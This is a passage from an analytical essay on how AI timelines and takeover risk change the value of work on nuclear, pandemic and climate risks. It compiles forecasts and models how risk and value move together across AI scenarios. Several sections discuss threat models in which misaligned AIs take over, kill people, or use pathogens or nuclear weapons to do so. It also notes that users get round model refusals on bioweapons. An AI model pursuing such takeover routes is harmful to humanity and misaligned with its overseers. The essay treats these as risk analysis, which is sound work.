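Grantmakers outside AI disagree about how much this should change what they do. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, thinks most have not taken timelines into account. Conrad, who funds alternatives to animal protein, gives transformative AI at least a 50% chance of arriving within one to six years. Conrad compares this with the 2024 American election, when global health and climate funders faced a roughly 50% chance of a Trump victory and mostly failed to prepare for the cuts that followed.

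Conrad advises grantmakers who are staying in their field to fund work on whatever will still hold progress back if research speeds up. For cultivated meat, that makes work on regulation look better than laboratory work. One reader found it strange to accept such short timelines without considering a move into AI grantmaking. Conrad agreed that people should consider it, but expects few to switch, partly because their expertise is in their current field.

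Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has sped up its health spending mostly for reasons other than AI. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it raised the year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion, chiefly because it expects much more money for such work later. AI progress was a secondary reason. If the world handled transformative AI safely, everyone could become so much richer that poor countries would need less aid, so a fixed pot of money should be spent sooner. The funder's leaders have different AI timelines. When Reid announced another $3.5 billion in November, the two reasons given for speeding up were expected future funding and the time charities need to grow.

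That argument and the window argument both favour spending early, the first because need falls after the transition and the second because of the risk before it. For nuclear or pandemic work that takes effect at once, each year of delay within a five-year window loses a fifth of the protection. Deena Mousa, who wrote a Coefficient Giving call for research on global health and transformative AI, notes that global health philanthropy has historically assumed relative continuity with the past.

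Some funders of work on nuclear war and pandemics are expanding. Longview, which advises large donors, enlarged its nuclear and AI teams in late 2025 and entered 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers and six AI grantmakers. One of Coefficient Giving's AI teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while others hedge across different dates, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team also asked for new proposals in 2026, partly because AI is progressing fast and could make biological weapons easier to develop. That would raise the yearly risk even as the window gets shorter.

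## Estimating yearly risks that change with AI

The example has so far used a yearly risk of 0.1% in every scenario and year. A realistic hazard rate has to start from published estimates for each of the four kinds of hazard. AI may change those hazards before the transition, and by different amounts in futures that go well and futures that go badly.

### Baseline figures for the four hazards

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are the usual starting point because they measure the risk of existential catastrophe, which is what h represents. For the next hundred years, Ord gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. These total about 3.5% per century, or 0.036% a year, roughly a third of the rate in the example. Engineered pandemics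 make up 94% of the total, so a model that adopts Ord's numbers relies almost entirely on that one estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that readers may anchor on these figures too strongly.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book came out, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new risk estimates. Climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5-4.5°C to 2.5-4°C. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States had only two years left, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace,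 had left the field. The news on pandemics was mixed. Governments handled Covid badly and then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, but scientists had several vaccines ready within a year.

Most nuclear forecasts concern events far less severe than extinction. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5%, with the middle half of the experts' answers between 1% and 18.5%. The median superforecaster said 1%.

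Estimating the risk of extinction also requires guessing how likely such a war is to cause it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance that nuclear war would cause extinction. Nuclear experts gave 8% and 0.55%. These medians imply that about one such war in 54 would end in extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and about one in 15 by the experts'. The two groups disagreed more about whether such a war would cause extinction than about whether it would happen.

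Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after disasters, puts the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 170 billion. Ord's yearly figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 1.7 million times higher. Grilo takes the geometric mean of two estimates. He extrapolates the first from the death tolls of past wars. He gets the second by multiplying a 1.31% yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war, a 4.22% chance that the war leaves the world with too little food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the famine ends in extinction.

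That last number is the weakest. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, and a species' chance of dying out in an ordinary year is weak evidence of its chance when crops fail worldwide. Grilo also cites a guess by Luke Oman, who has modelled nuclear winter, that a very severe one would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Using the top of that range in the second estimate gives about 1 in 18 million a year, still 180 times lower than Ord's figure.

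Much of the remaining gap concerns indirect effects. A nuclear war could bring down governments, power grids, finance and trade, and a society that survived this might recover badly or not at all. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects it to severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Grilo replies that the death tolls of past wars already include disease and starvation, that humanity would very probably recover from a collapse, and that anyone worried about which values shape the future would do better to work on AI. But Grilo accepts that whether near-term extinction risk is a good proxy for the long-term importance of nuclear war is a crucial question. If it is a good proxy, nuclear war adds nothing to h, and the case for preventing it rests on saving lives in the near term.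 Even using Ord's figure, it adds only 0.001% a year.

Natural pandemics kill many people but pose little risk of extinction. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated a 22% chance that, within ten years, a natural pandemic would kill over a million people in a single year. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that explains how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

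Engineered pathogens could be worse, but estimates of the risk conflict. Ord rates them more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, and they make up most of his total. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament ranked biological risk below nuclear and AI risk, for catastrophe and for extinction. Both sets of estimates predate a 2024 warning from leading biologists, who called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria. These synthetic organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life and might escape predators and immune systems.

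Climate change and natural hazards add little to h on most accounts. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, though Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used how long the genus *Homo* has survived to put the yearly chance of extinction from natural hazards below 1 in 870,000. Seth Baum cautions that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems that keep modern people alive, so this record may understate the danger now.

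The table converts these figures to yearly rates.

| Hazard | Outcome | Source | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Over 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 1 in 400 (experts), 1 in 2,000 (superforecasters) |
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear war | Extinction | Grilo, 2024 | 1 in 170 billion |
| Natural pandemic | Over 1 million deaths in a year | Samotsvety, 2024 | 1 in 40 |
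| Natural pandemic | Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 1 in a million |
| Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Climate change | Over 1 million deaths in a year | Samotsvety, 2024 | 1 in 400 |
| Climate change | Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Natural hazards | Extinction | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2019 | below 1 in 870,000 |

Spreading a century's risk evenly over its years hides any trend within it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the average yearly risk of nuclear extinction up to 2100 at nearly eight times the average up to 2030. If engineered pandemics are also getting easier to cause, a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 is probably too high for 2027 and too low for 2060, and AI could make the higher risk arrive sooner.

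### How AI changes the yearly risk of a pandemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants estimated the probability of such an epidemic in 2028, then said how it would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

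The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a risk for 2028 nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. They might not stand by that now, because they thought the capability was years away and may have imagined it arriving with other changes that hadn't yet happened in 2025.

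The experts' median estimates imply that safeguards would undo about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

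A model that does well on a troubleshooting test can't necessarily teach a beginner to do the work. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in mid-2025 with a randomised trial of 153 novices, who tried over eight weeks to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Of those with access to the internet alone, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The difference was not statistically significant.

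Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecasts were 12% and 27%, so the trial found that AI helped far less than most had expected. Yet when the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This small change suggests that novices' laboratory skills account for only part of the risk the forecasters have in mind.

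The same forecasters would have raised their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial had shown 25% of the AI group succeeding, compared with 5% of the control group. They thought this was unlikely to happen soon, and predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the models in the trial are now well over a year old and the experts in the earlier survey expected AI's progress on the virology test to come years later than it did.

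GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by a lone individual. With AI's help, the yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with wide uncertainty.

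AI therefore multiplies the risk by about five in the expert survey and by nearly seven in GovAI's model, before any safeguards. Applying the factor of five to Ord's figure for engineered pandemics would raise the total hazard rate from 0.036% to about 0.17% a year, but it would count some progress twice, because Ord's figure already allows for biology getting easier over the century. The forecasts also concern epidemics that kill 100,000 people. Making a pathogen that could kill everybody would probably take new science, so helping someone do that is different from helping a novice copy a known influenza virus.

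### How AI changes the risk of nuclear war

The nearest equivalent for nuclear war is a policy question in the survey by Williams and colleagues. Participants were asked to suppose that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and communication systems, and stopped using high-risk AI there. The median expert expected this to cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Participants were told to count only the effects of the policy itself, not what an agreement would reveal about relations between the countries. Their answers therefore suggest that the median expert attributes at least 20% of the risk to AI in these systems, and the median superforecaster at least 7%.

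The survey also shows that spending might remove little of that risk. Experts gave the agreement a 20% chance of happening, or 30% if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it. Superforecasters said 9% and 12%. Multiplying the extra chance of success by the effect of the policy gives an expected proportional cut in the risk of about 2% using the experts' medians and 0.2% using the superforecasters'. These are among the few estimates of r that include a dollar cost, though they apply to wars that kill ten million people and not to existential catastrophe.

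AI in command systems is only one way AI could affect nuclear risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a launch, and that the greater danger is AI making humans more likely to start a war, for example through arms races and miscalculation. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of military science into a decade. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on missile submarines that an enemy cannot find, and much better detection could undermine it. A country that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to use its weapons first.

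Forecasters are less worried about submarines. When Williams and colleagues asked participants how their estimate would change if missile submarines had become more detectable by 2030, the median participant reported no change. But that question was about a gradual improvement, while in OpenAI's scenario the science gets decades ahead of the submarines' design. Neither source gives a yearly figure for that scenario, so a modeller who wants one has to guess.

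### When risk and value move together

The formula in the second section has a separate R for each scenario, so the yearly risk can differ between them. Modellers often simplify by using one hazard rate for every scenario, as the example does. This independence assumption means that learning whether AI will go well would not change the estimated yearly risk from non-AI hazards. Rethink Priorities makes this kind of assumption in its models.

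The cost of the assumption depends on the covariance of R and v, which measures whether the two tend to be high in the same futures. To calculate it, subtract the mean of each quantity from its value in each future, multiply the two differences, and average the results using the scenario probabilities. Then:

mean of (R × v) = (mean of R) × (mean of v) + covariance of R and v

Suppose two worlds are equally likely, each with a ten-year window. In one, AI is aligned, so v is 1, and in the other, AI takes over, so v is 0. The average yearly risk is 0.1% in every row of the table below, and the rows differ only in how that risk is split between the two worlds.

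| Yearly risk, aligned world | Yearly risk, takeover world | Mean R × mean v | Covariance | True mean of R × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.497% | -0.248% | 0.249% |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.498% | 0 | 0.498% |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.497% | +0.248% | 0.745% |

When the takeover world is riskier, three-quarters of the catastrophes happen where there is no future to save, and non-AI risk work is worth half of what the independent estimate gives. When the aligned world is riskier, the work is worth 1.5 times that estimate. The first and last rows differ by a factor of three, so a modeller who knew the average risk exactly could still be wrong by that much.

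In practice, yearly risk won't match AI outcomes perfectly. If 70% of low-risk worlds ended up aligned, and only 30% of high-risk ones, the true value would be about 20% below the independent estimate instead of 50%. The delay scenario also weakens the effect. In the three-scenario example, yearly risks of 0.05% under alignment, 0.15% under takeover and 0.1% under delay lower the programme's value by 23%. Swapping the alignment and takeover risks raises it by 23%. Even with equal yearly risks, the example has some covariance, which caused the earlier 12% error from multiplying the two averages.

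### Why the riskier worlds might be the worse ones

A government that can't regulate AI companies will probably also be bad at screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thought safeguards would cut the epidemic risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a threefold difference, about the same as in the two-world example. If the countries that adopt these safeguards are also the ones that handle AI carefully, the first row of the table is closer to the truth. The link is unlikely to be perfect, since a country can be good at public health and reckless about AI.

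Arms races have the same effect. Ord describes how competition between AI developers encourages them to cut corners on safety, and how in 2023 the race spread from a few laboratories to the world's largest companies. If governments race as well, their rivalry raises the chance of both AI takeover and nuclear war. If the United States and China trusted each other enough to slow down AI, both risks would be lower.

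A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives some indirect evidence. AI experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves about 5% for other causes. With slow progress, the experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5%.

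The risk from other causes is 5% at both speeds, but this is weak evidence that h is independent of AI progress, because the survey sorts catastrophes differently from the model. An epidemic that a terrorist started with AI's help could count as AI-related in the survey, while the model includes it in h. Some forecasters also argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. The survey has therefore probably counted the part of h that varies with AI progress as AI-related.

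### Why biological risk might be highest in the safer worlds

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite correlation. The post replies to people who want to build superintelligence quickly because it could protect humanity from other extinction risks, especially engineered pathogens.

Its argument begins with the risks AI creates before it is powerful enough to protect anyone. Companies can train their models to refuse requests for help with bioweapons, but users find ways around refusals, and some competitor will train its models less well. Even perfect refusals would not be enough, according to the post, because AI speeds up biology as a whole. Today nobody knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. If humanity would have learned how within a hundred years without AI, and AI fits a hundred years of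 research into ten, somebody could know by 2036 without asking an AI for help with a weapon.

The danger then lasts until AI can eliminate it, which according to the post would require AI, or a government using it, to control nearly all of science. Biological risk is therefore lowest when very little time passes between AI that speeds up biology and superintelligence that controls everything. But this also gives people the least time to solve alignment, which makes takeover most likely. Slower progress gives them more time for alignment but exposes them to engineered pandemics for longer.

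If that is right, R is large where v is large, so the covariance for biological risk is positive. In the delay scenario, the slowest of the three in the example, AI might speed up biology for decades without ever being able to police it. Doubling the yearly risk to 0.2% in that scenario, and leaving it at 0.1% in the other two, raises the value of the 1% cut by 52%, to 0.000165. The delay scenario then accounts for 70% of the programme's value.

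One commenter on the post objected that AI speeds up dangerous research but none of the systems for managing it. The same commenter compared biology with computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model can find many flaws, but defenders with even a short head start can use it to fix them first. Another accepted much of the analysis but argued that developers and governments could steer AI as well as speed it up or slow it down, for example by training it on data for spotting outbreaks or using it to monitor purchases of dangerous materials. The commenter thought this could gain a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount.

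The post dismisses the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant because any sufficient advance in knowledge raises the ability to make an extinction-level pathogen from roughly zero to something above it. That is a mistake in an expected-value model, because h depends on how far the risk rises, which defences affect. The expert survey partly supports both views, since the estimated epidemic risk rose from a 0.3% baseline to 1.25% without safeguards, but only to 0.4% with them.

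The comparison with computer security may be too hopeful, however, because a vaccine has to be made and injected, while a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. One commenter thought that defenders would win in computer security but was not confident that they would in biology, since an attacker could also target crops or ecosystems. The commenter also judged the United States less able to handle a pandemic now than before Covid. They doubted the post's starting point too, guessing that a state with about $100 million could have made a world-ending pathogen decades ago. If so, AI increases an existing risk, mainly by letting more small groups do what only states could do before.

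This commenter also objected that the argument would count against the Internet, which spreads knowledge, brings extremists together and makes laboratory equipment easier to buy. The commenter guessed that the Internet had at least quadrupled the risk of someone deliberately making such a pathogen, yet few people conclude that nobody should have built it. The objection is a fair challenge to using the argument as a case for stopping AI, but it doesn't affect the claim about covariance, because a technology can be worth having and still raise h.

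Nuclear risk may not follow the same pattern. Rapid progress, with a century of military science in ten years, would upset deterrence most, and it is also the scenario in which experts expect the most danger from AI itself. The covariance could then be negative for nuclear war and positive for pandemics, and a single hazard rate covering both would hide the difference. Estimating h separately for each hazard in each scenario takes more guesses, but a modeller can at least check each one against an argument. For biology, slow progress also leaves more time for defences that Ord favours because they can't help an attacker, such as air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light and routine genetic sequencing of waste water to catch new diseases early.

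## Valuing work in worlds that end in misaligned takeover

In the three-scenario example, the takeover scenario adds nothing to the value of the 1% programme, because the future after a takeover is worth 0. This reflects the common but overly strong claim that preventing a nuclear war is worthless if AI later takes over. Even if takeover is certain, people who would have died in the war live until it happens, and some may live beyond it. The future the AIs build might also be worth something, or be worse than nothing, and some of the work that prevents wars and pandemics could make takeover less likely.

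### Lives and years before the takeover

Suppose a programme prevents a war that would have killed 100 million people, and an AI takeover kills everyone five years later. The programme has given 100 million people five more years each, or 500 million life-years. Without the takeover, and with 40 years left for each person, it would have given them 4 billion life-years, so the takeover destroys seven-eighths of the benefit. The fraction that survives depends on the gap between when the war would have happened and the takeover. It is a quarter if the gap is ten years and a fortieth if it is one year.

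This calculation assumes that a takeover kills everyone, which many people doubt. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. If AIs held all the power and did not care about people at all, their industry would probably kill everyone as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that industry by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a tiny preference for human survival could be enough to make them do it. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least that much preference at 85%, and the chance that they have it and it is enough at about 70%. The fighting and killing during the takeover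 is a separate danger.

If half of the people die at the takeover and the rest live out their normal lives, preventing the war saves 2.25 billion life-years. The 100 million people saved from the war each live 5 more years before the takeover, and the 50 million who survive the takeover live another 35. The total is four and a half times what it would be if the takeover killed everyone. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10-15%, partly because alignment work good enough to produce that concern would probably have prevented the takeover. Another estimated that a takeover would kill 89% of people, which would reduce the life-years saved to about 0.9 billion.

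Greenblatt thinks these disagreements shouldn't change what most people do, since humans lose control of the long-term future either way. That is right for a longtermist, but for someone who counts only people alive today, lowering the expected deaths from 90% to 25% raises the benefit of preventing the war from 0.85 billion life-years to 3.1 billion. Some survivors might also have lives hardly worth living, which would lower all these figures.

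In the three-scenario example, the 1% programme saves about 1.5 million lives in expectation, about 160,000 of them in takeover worlds. But the example counts only existential catastrophes, and in a takeover world it matters little whether civilisation would have recovered from a disaster. The value of preventing a disaster then depends mainly on how many people it would have killed and how soon. A funder who is confident of takeover should therefore favour work against likely disasters of ordinary size, such as a bad influenza pandemic, over work against the rare pathogen that could end humanity.

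### What an AI-controlled future is worth

Longtermists need to assign a value, v in the takeover row, to the future that follows a takeover. Extinction is 0 on this scale, so v is positive if a universe run by misaligned AIs is better than one with nobody in it, and negative if it is worse.

Longtermists usually put v close to zero. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, groups misaligned takeover with extinction as a roughly zero-value future. On this view, the survival of some humans adds little value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas but creates a future of almost no value, and it counts this as an existential catastrophe.

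Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar view in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors and want nothing that humans want. They are pessimistic because they think a superintelligence might not be conscious and, if it were, probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They also think it would probably take the resources that any other civilisation would need, since most possible minds place no value on the existence of minds unlike themselves. Soares tells a story about an AI that turns galaxies into elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

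Yudkowsky and Soares also quote people who worry less. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital beings.

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives a fuller argument for a positive value from a total utilitarian perspective. Total utilitarianism holds that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Barnett doubts that aligned AIs are more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, two reasons a total utilitarian might prefer them. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, and most theories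 explain it by kinds of information processing that AIs could share. Aligned AIs may not create more conscious beings because few humans are total utilitarians, and Barnett expects people who controlled aligned AI to spend their wealth mainly on themselves. AIs that learn from human writing would also pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Barnett concludes that alignment work might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though it would clearly be good for people alive today.

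Barnett quotes an objection by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano thinks people sympathise with future AIs because they compare them to children, though a comparison to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe doing its equivalent of maximising profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

A further difficulty is that Barnett's argument concerns unaligned AIs in general, while v is an average over the ones that seize power. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out that a takeover would suggest that the developers' alignment methods had failed completely. The failure would mostly be in teaching the AI norms such as not lying, but the takeover would also be some evidence that the developers had failed to give it good values. AIs that take over are therefore probably worse than the average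 unaligned AI. One person who accepted this reasoning still guessed that an AI-controlled future would have 10-30% of the value of a human-controlled one.

Negative estimates of these worlds' value come mainly from people who give extra weight to suffering. A superintelligence might build huge numbers of worker programs to carry out its plans. If pain were an efficient way to steer these programs, as evolution uses it to steer animals, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid it. Greenblatt also mentions that training could give AIs distorted preferences about humans, and that some of the resulting futures could be somewhat worse than nothing. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, and probably much less bad than a universe designed to produce suffering. MacAskill estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, but expects future civilisations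 to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

The size of v also depends on what one expects an aligned future to contain. If value grows with resources, humans who kept only the Earth would have less than a billionth of what they might have had, and v would be practically zero. If the future holds at most 30 billion more people, as the projection Thorstad cites suggests, all of them could live on Earth, and very little would be lost in a takeover that left humans in peace there.

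### Changing v in the example

The table shows the effect of changing v for the takeover scenario while keeping the rest of the three-scenario example fixed. The last column gives the fall in takeover risk that would be worth as much as the whole 1% programme.

| Worth of the takeover future (v) | Value of the 1% programme | Value of lowering takeover risk by one percentage point | Equivalent fall in takeover risk |
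|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.000089 | 0.0198 | 0.0045 points |
| 0 | 0.000109 | 0.0099 | 0.011 points |
| 0.2 | 0.000113 | 0.0079 | 0.014 points |
| 1 | 0.000129 | 0 | none is enough |

Raising v from 0 to 0.2 increases the programme's value by only 4%, because only 11% of the catastrophes in the example happen in takeover worlds. The same change lowers the value of AI safety work by 20%. Agreeing with Barnett about AI-controlled futures therefore weakens the case for AI safety work far more than it strengthens the case for pandemic work.

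*Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in MacAskill's series, observes that the usual case for preventing extinction requires a view only on the expected value of the future. If that value is negative in takeover worlds (v < 0), then helping humanity survive until the takeover does harm in those worlds, and the programme has to make up for this in the other scenarios. It easily does so in the example, where the total becomes negative only if v is below about -5.5, which would mean that a takeover is more than five times as bad as an aligned future is good.

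Under MacAskill's weights, the value could be that low if every takeover led to a universe full of suffering. If instead one takeover in twenty led to a future worth -10 and the rest to futures worth 0, v would average -0.5, which would lower the programme's value by 9% and raise the value of AI safety work by 50%.

For someone who thinks takeover is likely, v does not have to be as low for the programme's long-run value to be negative. With a 60% chance of takeover, a 10% chance of alignment and a 30% chance of delay, the threshold is about -1.15, leaving out the lives the programme saves before the takeover. But for anyone with these views, lowering takeover risk is a much better option than letting disasters happen. At that value of v, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.021, about 300 times the programme's value at v = 0.

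### How much risk leaves nobody in control

Greenblatt argues that most existential risk concerns who will control the universe's resources, and that very little of it is the risk that nobody will. Greenblatt put total existential risk at perhaps 30%, including the risk of lasting autocratic rule by humans, and the chance that nobody is ever in a position to use those resources at perhaps 0.1%. The 0.1% leaves out extinctions after which aliens, or a new intelligent species on Earth, could take humanity's place.

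On these figures, if the futures lost to takeover or autocracy are worth between 0.2 and 0, a 1% proportional cut in the risk of losing control is worth about 320 to 430 times as much as the same proportional cut in the risk that nobody is left. In the three-scenario example, takeover is only about 11 times as likely as a non-AI catastrophe (20% against 1.87%).

Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different outcomes. The example includes every permanent collapse, while Greenblatt's 0.1% would exclude some of them, since someone might eventually rebuild and use the resources. Using 0.1% as the window risk would therefore omit some of the catastrophes that nuclear and pandemic work prevents. The rest of the gap is a disagreement about probabilities. Greenblatt's figures are quick guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the two risks to be equal.

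### Work that makes takeover less likely

Pandemic work is much more valuable in takeover worlds if it also makes takeover less likely, as it might if a hostile AI tried to use a pathogen. In the three-scenario example, reducing takeover risk from 20% to 19.989% is worth as much as the programme's whole direct benefit.

Even a cut this small needs a justification. If a tenth of takeovers depended on a pathogen and the programme stopped 1% of those, takeover risk would fall by 0.02 percentage points, which is worth 1.8 times the direct benefit. But an AI that found this route closed might use another. If nine in ten of the blocked attempts succeeded some other way, the fall would be 0.002 points, worth 18% of the direct benefit. Nobody has data on any of these numbers, and the most important one is how often an AI has a good alternative.

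Weaker AIs probably have fewer ways to take over. Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would find it harder to take over securely while they were alive. Biological defences should therefore be most useful against early takeover attempts by AIs that are dangerous but not yet far beyond human ability, because a superintelligence could probably get round them.

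Defences could also save lives without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and that if there are many rogue AIs, one of them is more likely to benefit from a pandemic. Blocking those attacks would reduce deaths even if another AI took over later. A reader of the same notes argued that nuclear arsenals give an AI a ready-made way to kill most of humanity. If so, keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons would reduce deaths from takeover as well as from war.

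Rethink Priorities suggests that biosecurity work builds expertise and habits of international cooperation that could help in an AI crisis. It also suggests that progress on climate or access to resources might ease tensions between countries that are building AI, but describes this idea as more speculative. In the model, easing these tensions would need to lower takeover risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point to double a programme's value, so a modeller who adds this effect without a specific mechanism can justify almost any programme.

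Preventing a nuclear war could also raise takeover risk. A war that civilisation recovered from might delay AI by years, which would help if more time makes alignment more likely to succeed. One guess, from a debate about pausing AI, is that each year of delay lowers the chance of doom by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. If a war would delay AI by ten years, and the yearly risk of a war between the United States and Russia is the 0.38% that Shulman and Thornley report, then cutting that risk by 1% over ten years would raise takeover risk by at most 0.0004 percentage points. That would offset about 3% of the programme's direct benefit. A war could also leave governments more hostile and more careless with AI, so preventing one could instead lower takeover risk. Either way, the effect is small unless a delay reduces risk by far more than that guess.

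### When most of the value remains

Rethink Priorities has replied to the argument that nothing else matters because misaligned AI will destroy us. It points out that a worldwide nuclear war would also make most present work pointless, yet few people think everyone should work only on preventing one. AI may be more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but Rethink Priorities calls this a difference in degree. If there is, say, a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, work on other causes still matters in the other 90% of worlds. Rethink Priorities adds that some bad outcomes leave people alive under entrenched totalitarianism, or greatly expand factory farming, and that work to prevent those outcomes becomes more important.

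In the model, the 90% is exact if v is 0 after a takeover and the chance of takeover affects nothing else. For people alive today, the figure is slightly higher. If preventing 100 million deaths saves 40 years of life per person without a takeover and five years with a takeover, then a 10% chance of takeover leaves 3.65 billion of the 4 billion life-years, or 91%.

The reply fails when takeover is very likely. At a 90% chance of takeover, only a tenth of the long-run value remains. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is very likely to kill everyone if the world stays on its present course. On their view, pandemic or nuclear work has little long-run value unless it makes takeover less likely.

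The reply also overstates how much of the work's value remains if non-AI risks are higher in worlds that end in takeover. Suppose takeover has a 10% chance, and the yearly risk is three times as high in those worlds. A quarter of the catastrophes then happen in takeover worlds, so only 75% of the value remains. If the yearly risk were higher in the other worlds, more than 90% would remain.

One reader objected that the main case for AI work is that it matters more than other work, whether or not AI makes the other work useless. Rethink Priorities replied that it had addressed only the narrower claim, and that particular AI projects might still be the most important available.

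Another reader proposed a milder position, in which AI lowers the value of work on other causes by 50-90%. Takeover alone could cause a loss that large only if its probability were also about 50-90%. Someone who thinks takeover has a 10% or 20% chance, and still expects such a loss, must attribute most of it to futures that go well, where AI might do the same work itself.

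## Valuing survival until aligned superintelligence

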